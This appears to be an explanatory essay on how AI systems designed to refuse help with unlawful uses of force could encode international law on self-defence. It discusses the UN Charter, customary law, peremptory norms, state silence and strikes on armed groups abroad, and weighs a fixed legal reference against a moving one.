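# The frozen-law problem: AI limits on the use of force when international law changes

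## The law on force and AI systems built to obey it

The frozen-law problem concerns AI systems that work for governments and are designed to refuse to help with unlawful uses of force. Such a system needs a statement of the law on the use of force, or *jus ad bellum*, the international rules on when a state may resort to armed force. (International humanitarian law governs how armies must behave once fighting starts, and it applies equally to both sides, whoever was in the wrong.) The law on the use of force rests partly on a treaty text that has stood since 1945 and partly on unwritten rules that shift with what states do, claim and tolerate. A system tied to the law of one date may end up enforcing rules that states have since replaced, but if it follows the law as it changes, the government that owns it may be able to bring about some of those changes.

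In a hypothetical case, a government (the deploying state) orders its AI system to help plan an air strike on a nuclear site in another state, which has not attacked anyone. Officials believe the site will give that state a nuclear weapon, and the government's lawyers have written an opinion calling the strike self-defence. The system's designers built it to refuse unlawful uses of force, so its answer depends on whether the lawyers are right, or on whose view of the law it treats as right. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 raised closely related questions.

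### What the Charter forbids and permits

The central text is the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) obliges every member to refrain from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way at odds with the UN's purposes. Bombing a nuclear site on foreign soil falls within those words on almost any reading, so the strike is unlawful unless an exception covers it. RULAC's *Use of force*, a short summary from an online guide to the law of armed conflict, counts two generally accepted exceptions: authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence. (A state can also consent to foreign force on its own territory, which is no help here.)

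Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Security Council can find that a situation threatens the peace and authorise military action where sanctions and similar measures would be inadequate. This requires the votes of nine of its fifteen members and the agreement of all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so any one of the five can block it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member may vote on its own use of force. The Council is unlikely to condemn the strike if the deploying state or a close ally is a permanent member, and unlikely to approve it if a rival is one. An AI system that waited for the Council to settle the question might therefore wait indefinitely.

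States may also use force in self-defence. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" to it "if an armed attack occurs" against a member, until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Council. Not every use of force is serious enough to be an armed attack. RULAC cites a 1986 ruling by the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, that supplying weapons to another state's rebels did not amount to one.

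In the invented case nobody has attacked yet, and the Charter preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack "occurs". Read literally, that word rules out the government's case. Its lawyers' best reply is that the Charter calls the right "inherent". Lawyers have long recognised a customary right of self-defence older than the Charter, and some argue that the Charter left this right intact and that it allowed a state to strike first when an attack was imminent. Force against an attack said to be imminent is called anticipatory self-defence, while force against a threat that is not yet imminent is called preventive self-defence and is much harder to justify. Striking a site that might produce a bomb in a year or two looks preventive, though the government's lawyers have every incentive to describe the threat as imminent. Different writers use "pre-emptive" self-defence to mean one or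 the other, and RULAC lists the existence of any such right as still controversial.

A state with a right of self-defence must also meet two conditions that Article 51 does not mention. The force must be necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would deal with the attack, and proportionate, meaning roughly that it goes no further than defence requires. Both conditions are hard to apply to the strike. Necessity depends on whether inspections or negotiations could still work. Proportionality is normally judged against an actual attack, but here the planners would have to judge the strike against one that is only forecast.

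### Custom, opinio juris and peremptory norms

Customary international law applies alongside the Charter. It is unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The standard account is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) by the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that works on codifying and developing international law. Acceptance as law, or *opinio juris*, means that states recognise a legal right or duty to follow the practice. In the Commission's own example, governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this creates no rule because nobody thinks the law demands it. The Commission calls a belief about the law with no practice behind it "mere aspiration". The acceptance must come both from the states engaging in the practice and from those in a position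 to react to it. One government's strike on a nuclear site, even with that government's legal opinion attached, therefore falls well short of creating a new rule.

Textbooks tend to overstate how clear it is that the customary ban on force matches Article 2(4) exactly. The usual authority is the Court's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. An American reservation kept the Court from applying the Charter, so it turned to custom and found a ban on force there too. But the judges remarked that the two sources of law "do not overlap exactly". Pobjie (2024), in *Treaty versus Custom*, argues that the judgment leaves the question open, and reports the criticism that the Court inferred opinio juris from General Assembly resolutions without a wide survey of practice. Pobjie's own view is that the customary rule reflects the Charter rule, and that work on what counts as prohibited force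 should concentrate on interpreting the Charter.

This matters to a designer because, as Pobjie also points out, treaty and custom evolve in different ways and within different limits. A treaty's meaning can shift through the way its parties apply it, while a change in custom requires general practice and opinio juris. An AI system tied to the Charter and one tied to custom might give the same answer about the nuclear site today but different answers in twenty years.

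A peremptory norm (*jus cogens*) is harder to change than other rules, because states may not depart from it by agreement and only a later rule of the same rank can change it. Orakhelashvili, in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, traces the definition to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of examples, reprinted in The Geneva Observer's *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns*, includes the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. Aggression means the gravest unlawful uses of force. The list does not mention the rest of Article 2(4), but Pobjie treats the ban on force itself as peremptory. Either way, peremptory status does not settle the invented case, because lawful self-defence is not aggression and the dispute is over whether the strike is lawful self-defence.

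Peremptory norms are not necessarily permanent either. According to a United Nations summary of governments' debate on the Commission's work, Hungary's representative said that the content of such norms could change slightly over the decades and that the Commission had given no guidance on how to review them.

### What an AI system could treat as the law

A system's reference law is the set of texts, rulings and interpretations that its designers tell it to treat as the law. The UN Charter is the obvious place to begin, because it binds every UN member and, under Article 103, prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. Security Council decisions also bind members. But the Charter settles little. Article 51, for example, does not define an armed attack, so a system given only the Charter's text would need a definition from another source.

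Judges have filled some of the gaps in the law, but their rulings have a narrow legal effect. Under Article 59 of the International Court of Justice's Statute, a decision binds only the parties to the case, and only for that case. States come before the Court by consent, so many governments have never been party to a case about force. For all other states, Article 38 lists judicial decisions as a "subsidiary means" of determining the rules, in the same clause as the writings of scholars.

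*Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), a text from the International Law Commission's drafting committee, restates the position that later courts may follow an earlier ruling on the same point, but the ruling is not binding precedent unless a specific rule makes it so. Its weight depends on such things as the quality of its reasoning, how states received it, and whether later developments have overtaken it. The Commission adopted the text on first reading in 2026, a stage after which governments normally send comments before a final version. In its 2018 commentary, the Commission had already warned that judicial pronouncements on custom "do not freeze the law". The Court's rulings still matter, but a designer who loads the 1986 judgment into a system as permanently settled law for all states gives it a status that it does not have under the Statute.

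Resolutions of the UN General Assembly have the widest backing, since nearly every state has a vote there, but the Charter lets the Assembly only discuss matters of peace and security and make recommendations. According to the Commission, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself but can be evidence of one, particularly if its text purports to declare existing law and few states voted against it or abstained. The Assembly's Definition of Aggression is the most useful resolution for the invented case because, as RULAC notes, it offers guidance on which armed actions are serious enough to count as an armed attack. A designer who included it would benefit from adding the voting record and states' explanations of their votes, since much of a resolution's legal weight depends on them.

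Expert manuals come closest to rules a machine could apply directly. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out 56 numbered rules with commentary, including three on anticipatory self-defence. The drafters disclaim any binding force but present the rules as an objective assessment of existing law, while accepting that others may disagree. The twelve experts, who included former heads of the Norwegian and Canadian military legal services, all came from Israel, Europe or North America. This counts against the manual as a statement of what states in general accept, because the Commission's 2025 text makes representativeness a test of how much weight such works deserve and gives particular standing to views that coincide across legal systems and regions. A designer must therefore choose between an authority that binds everyone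 but barely addresses the question of the nuclear site and a manual that has ready-made rules on striking first but no binding force.

### Law-following AI and the dilemma

*Law-Following AI* (2025), an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, is the fullest statement of the idea that AI agents should be built to obey the law. It proposes that agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their principal and the risk is worth taking. A government staffed by henchmen would lose the check that now exists because some officials balk at unlawful orders. The article prioritizes core parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. Extending the proposal to the law on the use of force would be harder,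 because customary international law is not enacted by a legislature and disputes may never reach a court.

Telling the system to accept whatever the deploying state's lawyers conclude would make the step easy, but the restraint would then have no content of its own. In the invented case, the order to plan the strike arrives with the lawyers' opinion attached, so the system would refuse only when the government's own advice was already to stop. The lawyers may be honest and may have seen intelligence that no outsider has, so their view deserves some weight, especially on the facts. But they work for the government that wants the strike, and for purposes of custom their opinion is evidence of what that one state thinks the law is. This is why authorities that the deploying state did not write, or did not write alone, are appealing.

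The law can change after the dates of those authorities. A designer can give the system a fixed reference, meaning the reference law as it stood on a stated date, or a moving reference, meaning the reference law as it stands whenever the system acts. Few writers have applied this choice to AI and the law on force. The two arguments below are inferences from the legal materials, and none of the works named so far defends either one.

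The argument against holding AI systems to the law on force as it stood on a fixed date is that doing so closes the main route by which that law has been able to change. Customary law changes when some states act on a claim that is not yet law and others come to accept it. Suppose many states openly came to accept that a state may strike a nuclear site to stop an imminent attack. A system held to the earlier law would still refuse to plan the strike, enforcing a rule that no longer existed. It would also have refused to help with the early acts that brought about the change, so if many governments used such systems, the change might never have happened. Formal amendment is not much of an alternative, because Article 108 of the UN Charter requires ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The amendments that have passed concern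 the size of UN bodies and their voting rules, and the wording of Articles 2(4) and 51, which govern the use of force, has not changed since 1945.

**Against a moving reference.** The law at any given moment depends on what states have claimed, done and tolerated, and the state deploying the system is one of them. It can publish a legal opinion calling the strike self-defence, carry out a first strike without the system, and point to the governments that failed to protest. If the system counts all this as evidence that the law has changed, it will help with the next strike. The government will have loosened the restraint through the conduct it was meant to prevent, without ever having to order the system to break the law.

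## How the customary law on force changes

The customary law on force changes only when other states widely and consistently accept the legal claim behind a government's use of force. One government's strike and legal opinion are not enough. No one announces when a new rule has formed, so lawyers argue about it afterward from the record, and competent lawyers can disagree about what the same record shows.

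The usual tests for whether a customary rule exists are in the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom, a set of sixteen short, non-binding propositions. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2018 and encouraged their circulation. The Commission had begun the project as a study of the "formation and evidence" of custom, but it changed the title in 2013 and dropped the word "formation". The conclusions therefore give a method for deciding whether a rule exists at a given time, and anyone who wants to know how a rule forms has to work out the sequence from the tests.

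### From one state's claim to a general rule

The process usually starts when a state does something and says why it is lawful. Almost anything a state does or says can count as practice, including military operations, letters to other governments, legislation and court decisions. The Commission ranks no form of practice above another. But the practice must come from states or, in some cases, international organisations. Other actors' conduct matters only as background for assessing what states do. It would follow that a company does not make custom by writing a rule on self-defence into an AI product, although a government that adopted the rule for its armed forces might.

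The stated justification matters as much as the act. In the 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and American officials publicly gave reasons such as a country's ideology, level of armaments and foreign policy. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice treated these as statements of policy. The United States had never asserted a legal right to intervene on such grounds, and the judges said they had no authority to credit states with legal views those states had not put forward. If a government uses force without making a legal claim, other states have no claim to accept.

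A state that uses force usually makes its legal claim in the report to the Security Council that Article 51 requires. The Court found no duty to report in customary law. It still treated the United States' failure to report as a sign that the government might not have believed its own claim of self-defense, and noted that the United States had once made the same argument in the Council.

Other states then support the claim, protest or say nothing. Silence can count as acceptance if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Support counts only if it is for the legal claim, so a government that calls a strike understandable or welcomes its results has not accepted that it was lawful. The two sides in a dispute cannot settle the content of customary law between themselves. Nicaragua and the United States largely agreed on the content of the customary ban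 on force, but the Court said that it still had to check their shared view against general practice.

The Commission requires a practice that is "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent", so one accepted claim is not enough to make a rule. It sets no minimum number of states or length of time. Because the practice must be representative, a bloc cannot easily make law for everyone. Strikes by ten allies acting together are weaker evidence of a rule than strikes by ten states with different interests. If a government defends a kind of strike when it carries one out but condemns the same thing when a rival does it, the Commission says its practice may be given less weight. Practice and opinio juris each need their own evidence, so a long list of air strikes does not establish a rule by itself.

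Many claims fail, and Christian Tams describes several in his chapter of O'Connell, Tams and Tladi's *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (2019). In the 1970s and 1980s South Africa and Southern Rhodesia claimed a right of "hot pursuit" on land, which would let them chase armed opponents into a neighbouring country. Other governments gave the claim little support, and states stopped making it after Zimbabwe became independent and South Africa ended its raids. States have also stopped pleading armed reprisals, which are strikes meant to punish an earlier wrong, and they no longer plead necessity as a separate ground for using force, though that defence is popular in other areas of international law. Tams's explanation is that self-defence was the safer plea, because the Charter mentions it, while the other pleas required a state to argue for an exception that the Charter does not contain.

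If a claim does succeed, a state that dislikes the new rule can stay outside it as what the Commission calls a persistent objector. The state must have objected while the rule was forming, made its objection clear to other states, and maintained it ever since. Usually an objector escapes a new duty. If the new rule instead permitted force, the objector would presumably keep its old protection, and other states could rely on the permission only against countries that had accepted it. Whether a strike was lawful would then depend on whose territory it hit, so an AI system that applied custom would need a record of objections as well as a list of rules. The Commission also recognises particular custom, which applies only among a limited number of states that accept it. A group of allies could in principle develop such a rule without changing the law for anyone else.

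### When a plea confirms the rule and when it may change it

In paragraph 186 of the 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice said that it did not expect perfect compliance with a customary rule. The rule survives if states' conduct is generally consistent with it and if states treat departures as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. The court added that when a state does what the rule seems to forbid but defends itself by pointing to an exception within the rule, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception really covers the facts.

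A system that only counted invasions and air strikes since 1945 would probably conclude that the ban on force had lapsed. Under paragraph 186, this would be a mistake, because the governments responsible nearly always claimed to be acting within the rule. The paragraph can seem too forgiving, since if even a far-fetched plea of self-defence confirms the ban, almost no amount of force could weaken it. But it also requires that other states generally treat the conduct as a breach. If they stopped doing so, the plea alone would not preserve the ban.

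Paragraph 207 deals with open attempts to change custom. The Court said only that a state's conduct may "tend towards" a modification of custom if the state justifies it legally by "a novel right or an unprecedented exception" and other states share that position in principle. The paragraph concerns the rule against intervening in other states' affairs, which overlaps with the ban on force but is separate from it. Applying the paragraph to force extends it, but the extension is natural because the Court relied on its general account of how custom forms. In the case before them, the judges found that no state had claimed a new right of intervention, so they never had to say how much support would have been enough.

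The distinction between the two paragraphs is harder to apply than it looks, because governments that want more freedom to use force seldom say they are proposing a new exception and instead claim self-defence. If a state bombs a military base abroad and falsely tells the Security Council that soldiers from the base had attacked it the day before, it has lied about the facts but made no claim about the law. If it admits that the host country's army did nothing, but argues that an attack by a militia living nearby is enough, it still cites Article 51 but is arguing for a wider exception. The law may shift if other governments accept that reasoning. In the invented case of the nuclear site, the lawyers could write either kind of letter, saying that a launch was hours away or that a bomb in two years' time is threat enough. A record showing only that the government had pleaded self-defence would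 not distinguish between them.

### Changing the law by rereading the Charter

States can also change how they interpret the Charter without changing custom. Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later practice in applying a treaty if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". The Convention is newer than the Charter, but the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) explain that the Convention's rules on interpretation are also custom and therefore cover older treaties.

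The "agreement of the parties" is hard to establish because the Charter has 193 parties. Practice that shows the agreement of only some of them has a lesser status under Article 32 of the Convention. An interpreter may, but need not, use it to confirm a meaning reached by ordinary methods, or to determine the meaning when those methods leave it obscure or lead to an absurd result. Johnston (2022), in *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources*, a thesis on how the law on force can change, concludes that a single UN member can prevent a reinterpretation of the Charter. Custom requires general acceptance and can form despite some opposition, so in principle it is easier to change. The difference may be smaller in practice, because parties can agree to an interpretation without saying so, and a state that wants to block one has to object.

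The accepted meaning of the UN Charter has departed from its text before. Article 27 refers to the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members, and an abstention is not obviously a concurring vote. The Council nevertheless adopted resolutions on which permanent members had abstained, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice upheld the practice because UN members had generally accepted it. But that change concerned voting procedure and did not remove any state's protection against attack.

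Authorities disagree about whether the law of self-defence changes through custom or through treaty interpretation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice reasoned that the words "inherent right" in Article 51 point to custom, and that the definition of an armed attack "is not part of treaty law". Tams argues that the requirement of an armed attack belongs to the treaty and that lawyers should interpret it by the ordinary methods for treaties. If the Court was right, a general practice could widen the meaning of armed attack even if a few states objected. If Tams is right, those objections could stop the new reading from counting as agreed, and its supporters would have to rely on arguments from the text or on the weaker kind of practice. A designer who told an AI system to "apply Article 51" would have to choose between these positions or let the system choose.

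### Baxter's paradox

Custom on force is also hard to identify separately from the Charter. When a state does what a treaty already requires, its conduct is weak evidence of custom, because the state may only be keeping its promise. The American lawyer R. R. Baxter saw that as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose behaviour could show what custom requires. When nearly every state has joined, little evidence of custom remains, even though such wide agreement might be expected to make custom easier to prove.

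Pobjie (2024), in *Baxter's Paradox and the Customary Prohibition of the Use of Force*, finds the ban on force an especially bad case of the paradox. Under many treaties, a member's conduct towards non-members falls outside the treaty and can count towards custom. Article 2(4) forbids force against any state, so it covers that conduct too. That leaves the behaviour of countries that had not yet joined the UN. Japan declared in 1951, five years before it joined, that it would follow the Charter's principles, and Switzerland accepted the Charter's obligations before joining in 2002. Such examples are too few to be a general practice. Judge Robert Jennings made the same point in his dissent in the Nicaragua case.

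The majority was not persuaded and relied on the parties' positions and General Assembly resolutions. Some scholars think the paradox is less serious than it sounds. James Crawford doubted that it was a real paradox, since treaty and custom plainly exist side by side, and Hugh Thirlway called it an inconvenience that lawyers need to ease rather than solve. Pobjie avoids most of the problem by arguing that Article 2(4) itself gave rise to the customary ban after 1945, a way of forming custom that the Court had recognised in its 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment. On that account, lawyers do not need a separate record of practice to show that the ban exists.

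That answer is less useful for later changes in the law. When a state bombs a militia abroad and writes to the Security Council under Article 51, its letter could be practice under the treaty, practice for custom, or both. Pobjie's point about compliance suggests, as a rule of thumb, that conduct counts towards custom if the state adds a statement showing that it has custom in mind. Many letters contain no such statement, so two people coding the same letters could agree on all the facts and still reach different totals for custom.

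### What peremptory status adds

In 1986 the Court quoted the International Law Commission's view that the ban on force is "a conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule, and noted that both parties had used similar language, but it did not itself rule that the ban is peremptory. If the ban is peremptory, both routes to change are harder, because only another peremptory rule can change it. A rule is peremptory only if the international community of states "as a whole" accepts that it allows no departure. Lawyers generally take this to mean a very large majority of states, but not necessarily all.

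Johnston argues that a peremptory norm raises the number of states that must accept a new customary rule. An ordinary customary exception might form with general support despite some opposition, but an exception to a peremptory ban needs close to the level of support that made the ban peremptory. Johnston also argues that the peremptory norm must change before the other rules or together with them. Otherwise, a new customary permission would conflict with a higher rule from the day it appeared.

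The peremptory rule also limits change by treaty. UN members could not agree to read Article 51 as allowing what a peremptory rule still forbade. Changing the peremptory rule alone would not be enough either. Johnston argues that narrowing it leaves the Charter unchanged. A strike could then comply with the peremptory rule but still violate Article 2(4). Every layer of the law has to change, and changing the treaty may require the agreement of 193 states.

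How much of this applies to self-defence depends on how much force the peremptory rule bans. If it bans all force except self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council, every enlargement of self-defence narrows it. If it bans only aggression, a modest enlargement might not affect it. The position of persistent objectors is similarly uncertain, because the Commission's 2018 conclusion on them expressly leaves peremptory norms aside. It is also odd to call a permission peremptory, since peremptory rules allow no departure and a state can always decline to use a permission. The best solution is to treat the whole ban, including its revised exceptions, as the later rule of the same rank.

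### The first state to act

Under any of these accounts, one state has to act first. A strike that a new rule would permit is unlawful until the rule exists. The International Law Commission requires states to act with "a sense of legal right or obligation", and the first state does not yet have that right. It seems the state must be either mistaken about the law or pretending to believe its strike is lawful. If custom requires sincere and correct belief from the start, it is hard to see how it could ever change.

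One answer is that opinio juris is acceptance of a claim and does not have to begin as a correct belief. The first state proposes that the law should allow what it has done, and other states accept or reject the proposal. This fits the wording of paragraph 207 well. It also means that the first strike may have been unlawful when it happened and may remain so, because the change applies only to later strikes.

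Governments prefer to say that there was never a breach, because the existing rule always covered the case and nobody had noticed until such a case came up. Sometimes this is true. Article 51 refers to an armed attack "against a Member" without saying who the attacker must be, so a state that fights back against an armed group can argue from the text itself. But a dishonest government would say the same thing, and if the claim is about what the Charter means, it must meet the stricter test of agreement among all the parties.

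States could also begin to change the law through statements. Pobjie reports that most scholars and courts now accept verbal acts as practice, and that most practice on the use of force consists of statements, claims and counter-claims. Governments could therefore declare a new exception, vote for it and defend it in debate before anyone relied on it, so nobody would have to break the law first. In 1986, however, the Court would not treat a rule as custom merely because states had declared that they recognised it. Pobjie also notes that the relative weight of practice and opinio juris remains in dispute. Still, if an AI system refused to help with a first strike, its government's diplomats could still try to change the law by arguing for the new rule.

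Some lawyers accept that new custom can develop from breaches of existing law. *Two or more wrongs make a right* (Kisla, 2021) examines whether many uses of force after 2001 changed the law even though a number of scholars considered them unlawful at the time. The traditional objection is that a wrongdoer should not gain rights from the wrong. Kisla takes the danger of abuse seriously and looks for limits in the requirement of opinio juris, general principles of law and peremptory norms.

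The first answer, in which one state makes a claim and others respond, seems the best. It requires no false belief, and it gives the states that respond the power to change the law. But it is awkward for a system built to obey the law, which would have to tell its government that the first strike is unlawful today, even though most of the world may later approve of the rule behind it.

### Self-defence against armed groups since 1986

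The longest-running test of how this law changes is whether a state attacked by an armed group based in another country may strike the group there. Tams traces the argument back at least to 1946, when Greece complained to the United Nations about foreign support for insurgents. It came up again in the late 1950s, when France raided Algerian independence fighters in Tunisia. The ban on force protects states, so bombing an armed group on foreign soil is on its face a wrong against the host state, which may have attacked nobody. Unless the host state consents, the striking state has to explain why the host must tolerate the attack.

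The question reached the International Court of Justice indirectly in 1986. The United States said it was defending El Salvador against Nicaragua, which it accused of supplying Salvadoran rebels. The Court took its test from the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression. Under that test, a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands across a border and the scale and effects of their violence would have amounted to an armed attack by regular troops. The definition also covers a state's "substantial involvement" in such an operation, but giving rebels arms or logistical help is not enough. The American plea was also weakened because El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack, or ask for help on that basis, until August 1984, years after the American operations began. The Court did not have to consider a group that had no state behind it.

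Al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001 came much closer to that situation. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1368 the next day and Resolution 1373 later that month, and the preambles of both affirm the inherent right of self-defence. Neither resolution names a state as the attacker or specifies against whom the right could be used. On 7 October the United States began its war in Afghanistan, where the Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda, and wrote to the Council that it was acting in self-defence.

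The Court returned to Article 51 in 2004, in an advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel had relied on self-defence and on the two resolutions. In paragraph 139 the Court described the right as existing "in the case of armed attack by one State against another State", and observed that Israel did not attribute the attacks to any foreign state. It added that the threat came from territory Israel itself controlled, so the situation differed from the one the resolutions addressed. JUSTICE, a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists that argues Israel's side, contends that if only states could commit armed attacks, the Court would not have needed to explain why the resolutions did not fit the facts. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, whom JUSTICE quotes, criticised the reasoning on different grounds, saying she could not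 see why an occupying power should lose the right to defend its civilians at home against attacks from the territory it occupies.

A year later, the International Court of Justice (2005) decided *Armed Activities*, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda. Uganda said that its army had crossed the border to stop rebel raids. The Court found by sixteen votes to one that Uganda had violated the ban on force. It saw no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was behind the raids, and held that the conditions for self-defence were missing. It then said it did not need to decide whether the law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. These statements are hard to reconcile, because rejecting the plea on the ground that no state sent the attackers seems to amount to rejecting it because they were irregulars. The American Society of International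 Law (ASIL) reports that the Court also remarked that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border would not seem a necessary or proportionate response to border raids. Uganda would therefore probably have lost even under a wider reading of armed attack.

The boldest claims came with the war against the Islamic State group in Syria. In September 2014 the United States told the Security Council that it was defending Iraq, at Iraq's request, and that the Syrian government could not or would not stop the group's attacks from Syrian soil. This "unwilling or unable" test is meant to explain why the host country loses its protection. Several allies sent letters with similar arguments. France claimed self-defence for its strikes in Syria after the November 2015 attacks in Paris. Syria objected to foreign strikes without its consent. In 2021 Mexico convened an informal meeting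 of Security Council members, where it questioned whether Article 51 extends this far.

Tams describes a debate between "restrictivists" and "expansionists", with a range of positions in between. Both sides rely on the same events. The restrictive reading, in its strict form, allows self-defence only against an armed attack by a state, or one for which a state is responsible. On the expansive reading, an armed group can commit an armed attack by itself, and many who hold this view add that the victim may strike the group in a host country that is unwilling or unable to deal with it.

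| Event | Restrictive reading | Expansive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua judgment, 1986 | A group's violence counts only if a state sent the group or was substantially involved | The Court was dealing with state support for rebels and had no independent group before it |
| Resolutions 1368 and 1373, 2001 | The Council recalled an existing right and did not extend it | The Council affirmed self-defence in response to an attack by a group |
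| Wall opinion, 2004 | Article 51 concerns attacks by one state on another | Israel's control of the territory made the case unusual |
| Armed Activities, 2005 | Uganda's plea failed because the Congo had not sent the rebels | The Court left large-scale attacks by irregular forces undecided |
| Strikes in Syria, from 2014 | A limited group of states made the claim, and silence from the rest proves little | Many states took part or reported under Article 51, and few protested |

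Much of the argument treats two claims as one, though they have different amounts of support. The first is that an armed group's attack can trigger the right of self-defence at all. The text of Article 51 does not rule this out, the Court avoided deciding it in 2005, and states well outside the American alliance have used force against groups abroad (Tams mentions Morocco and Tajikistan). Kisla recalls German officials saying that an armed group could commit an armed attack, and that they would not have said so two or three years earlier. Private remarks are poor evidence of opinio juris, but they suggest how such a change looks from inside a ministry.

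The "unwilling or unable" test has much weaker support. Kisla concludes that it fails the traditional test for custom. It might pass under the doctrine of specially affected states, which gives extra weight to the states whose interests a rule affects most. The phrase dates from the 1969 *North Sea* judgment, but the text of the Commission's sixteen conclusions does not include the doctrine, and scholars disagree about whether it exists. They would also have to settle which states count as specially affected. If only states that carry out strikes count, those that use force most would have the largest say in when force is lawful. Kisla asks whether the states where the strikes take place should count too. Including them would be fairer but would make the new rule harder to prove, because Syria was one of them. Basing the test on a new reading of the Charter is no easier, since open objections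 show that the parties have not agreed on that reading.

Tams reports that most observers think the expansionist view is gaining support, but warns against describing 2001 as a sudden turning point, because earlier practice was more varied than either side tends to admit. Probably the law has moved, or was always open, on whether an armed group can commit an armed attack, while the "unwilling or unable" test remains a claim that some states make and others reject. A reference law fixed in August 2001 would contain the Nicaragua judgment but neither of the resolutions. One fixed at the end of 2005 would also contain the "one State against another" wording and the Court's later refusal to decide about irregular forces. Neither version would settle whether an AI system should help its government strike a militia in a country too weak to control it.

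## How acceptance is measured, by people and by AI

An AI system with a moving reference needs a way to tell whether other states have accepted a claim. Votes, protests and letters of support are fairly easy to interpret. But most governments say nothing about most uses of force, and much of the argument over the "unwilling or unable" test is about what their silence means. International lawyers have a test for interpreting silence, but it works poorly for claims about force.

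### The legal test for silence

Under conclusion 10(3) of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom, a state's silence about a practice can be treated as acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction and the state was in a position to react. According to the commentary, a practice may call for a reaction if it affects the silent state's rights or interests, usually for the worse. A state is in a position to react if it knew of the practice, or if the practice was so public that it must have known, and if it had enough time and ability to respond. A state may also give another explanation for its silence.

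The commentary cites *Pedra Branca*, a dispute between Malaysia and Singapore over a small island. The island belonged to the Sultanate of Johor, now part of Malaysia, but Britain built a lighthouse there around 1850, and Singapore later claimed the island as Britain's successor. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 23 May 2008* (2008), sovereignty can pass to another state if the owner fails to respond to that state's open acts of ownership. The Court wrote that "silence may also speak", but only if the other state's conduct calls for a response. Because sovereignty over territory is so important, the evidence must also show any transfer "clearly and without any doubt". The Court awarded the island to Singapore.

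A dispute between two neighbours over one island is an awkward model for the law on force. Malaysia had an obvious reason to watch what Singapore did there. If a government bombs a nuclear site, the victim has an obvious reason to protest, but it is much less clear that a country on another continent must protest too or lose part of its legal protection. Azaria (2026) points out in *State silence in international law*, a speech to European government lawyers, that international courts have interpreted silence mainly in bilateral territorial disputes with facts from the nineteenth or early twentieth century. The Court's demand for clear proof applies more readily to the law on force. If a state cannot lose a small island through ambiguous silence, it would be odd if every state could lose part of its protection against attack that way.

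Lawyers have long disagreed about when a state's silence counts as acceptance. Azaria (2024), in *State Silence as Acceptance*, traces the argument to 1950, when Hersch Lauterpacht wrote about coastal states' claims to the seabed. He thought that frequent, uniform and public claims by the leading maritime powers could prove a new rule if nobody protested, and he said that states had a duty to protest. In 1954 I. C. MacGibbon argued more narrowly that silence counted only if a state needed to react to keep its right and knew, or should have known, what the other state was doing. Azaria criticises Lauterpacht for ignoring that weaker states were bound to be silent most of the time. Azaria's project found that 26% of the Court's decisions in the 1950s considered a state's silence, compared with 84% in the 2010s.

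### Four hundred reports and few replies

In *Quantum of Silence*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) studied what silence has meant in the law on force. With research assistants at Harvard Law School, they also catalogued the reports of self-defence that states had sent to the Security Council. The catalogue covers 24 October 1945 to 31 December 2018 and contains more than 400 reports, an average of five or six a year. Users can search it by the reporting state, the date, and whether the alleged attacker was a state or an armed group.

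They define silence as the lack of a publicly discernible response, so a government that complained only in private would count as silent. Most of the conduct and legal positions they examined drew no public response. A lawyer who treated silence as acceptance could therefore find broad support for nearly any claim in the catalogue, including claims that contradict one another.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that no "quantum of silence" has clear doctrinal force, so the number of silent states cannot by itself establish acceptance. They argue for a strong presumption that silence alone does not constitute acceptance of a claim about force, although other evidence could rebut it. Some forms of "qualified silence" may have legal effects, but they think the law does not establish precisely which ones do. An AI designer could therefore sensibly treat silence as non-acceptance by default, but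 would have no formula for identifying the exceptions.

Part of their case for caution is that the UN does not routinely tell all its members when a self-defence report arrives, so some governments are silent because they do not know there is anything to answer. Modirzadeh raised the matter at the informal meeting that Mexico convened in February 2021. According to Harvard Law School's *Modirzadeh briefs UN on self-defense and state silence*, she said that states were applying and shaping the law of self-defence against terrorism without routine participation by the vast majority of other states. Forty-one UN members spoke, and some discussed whether failing to answer these reports could amount to acquiescence.

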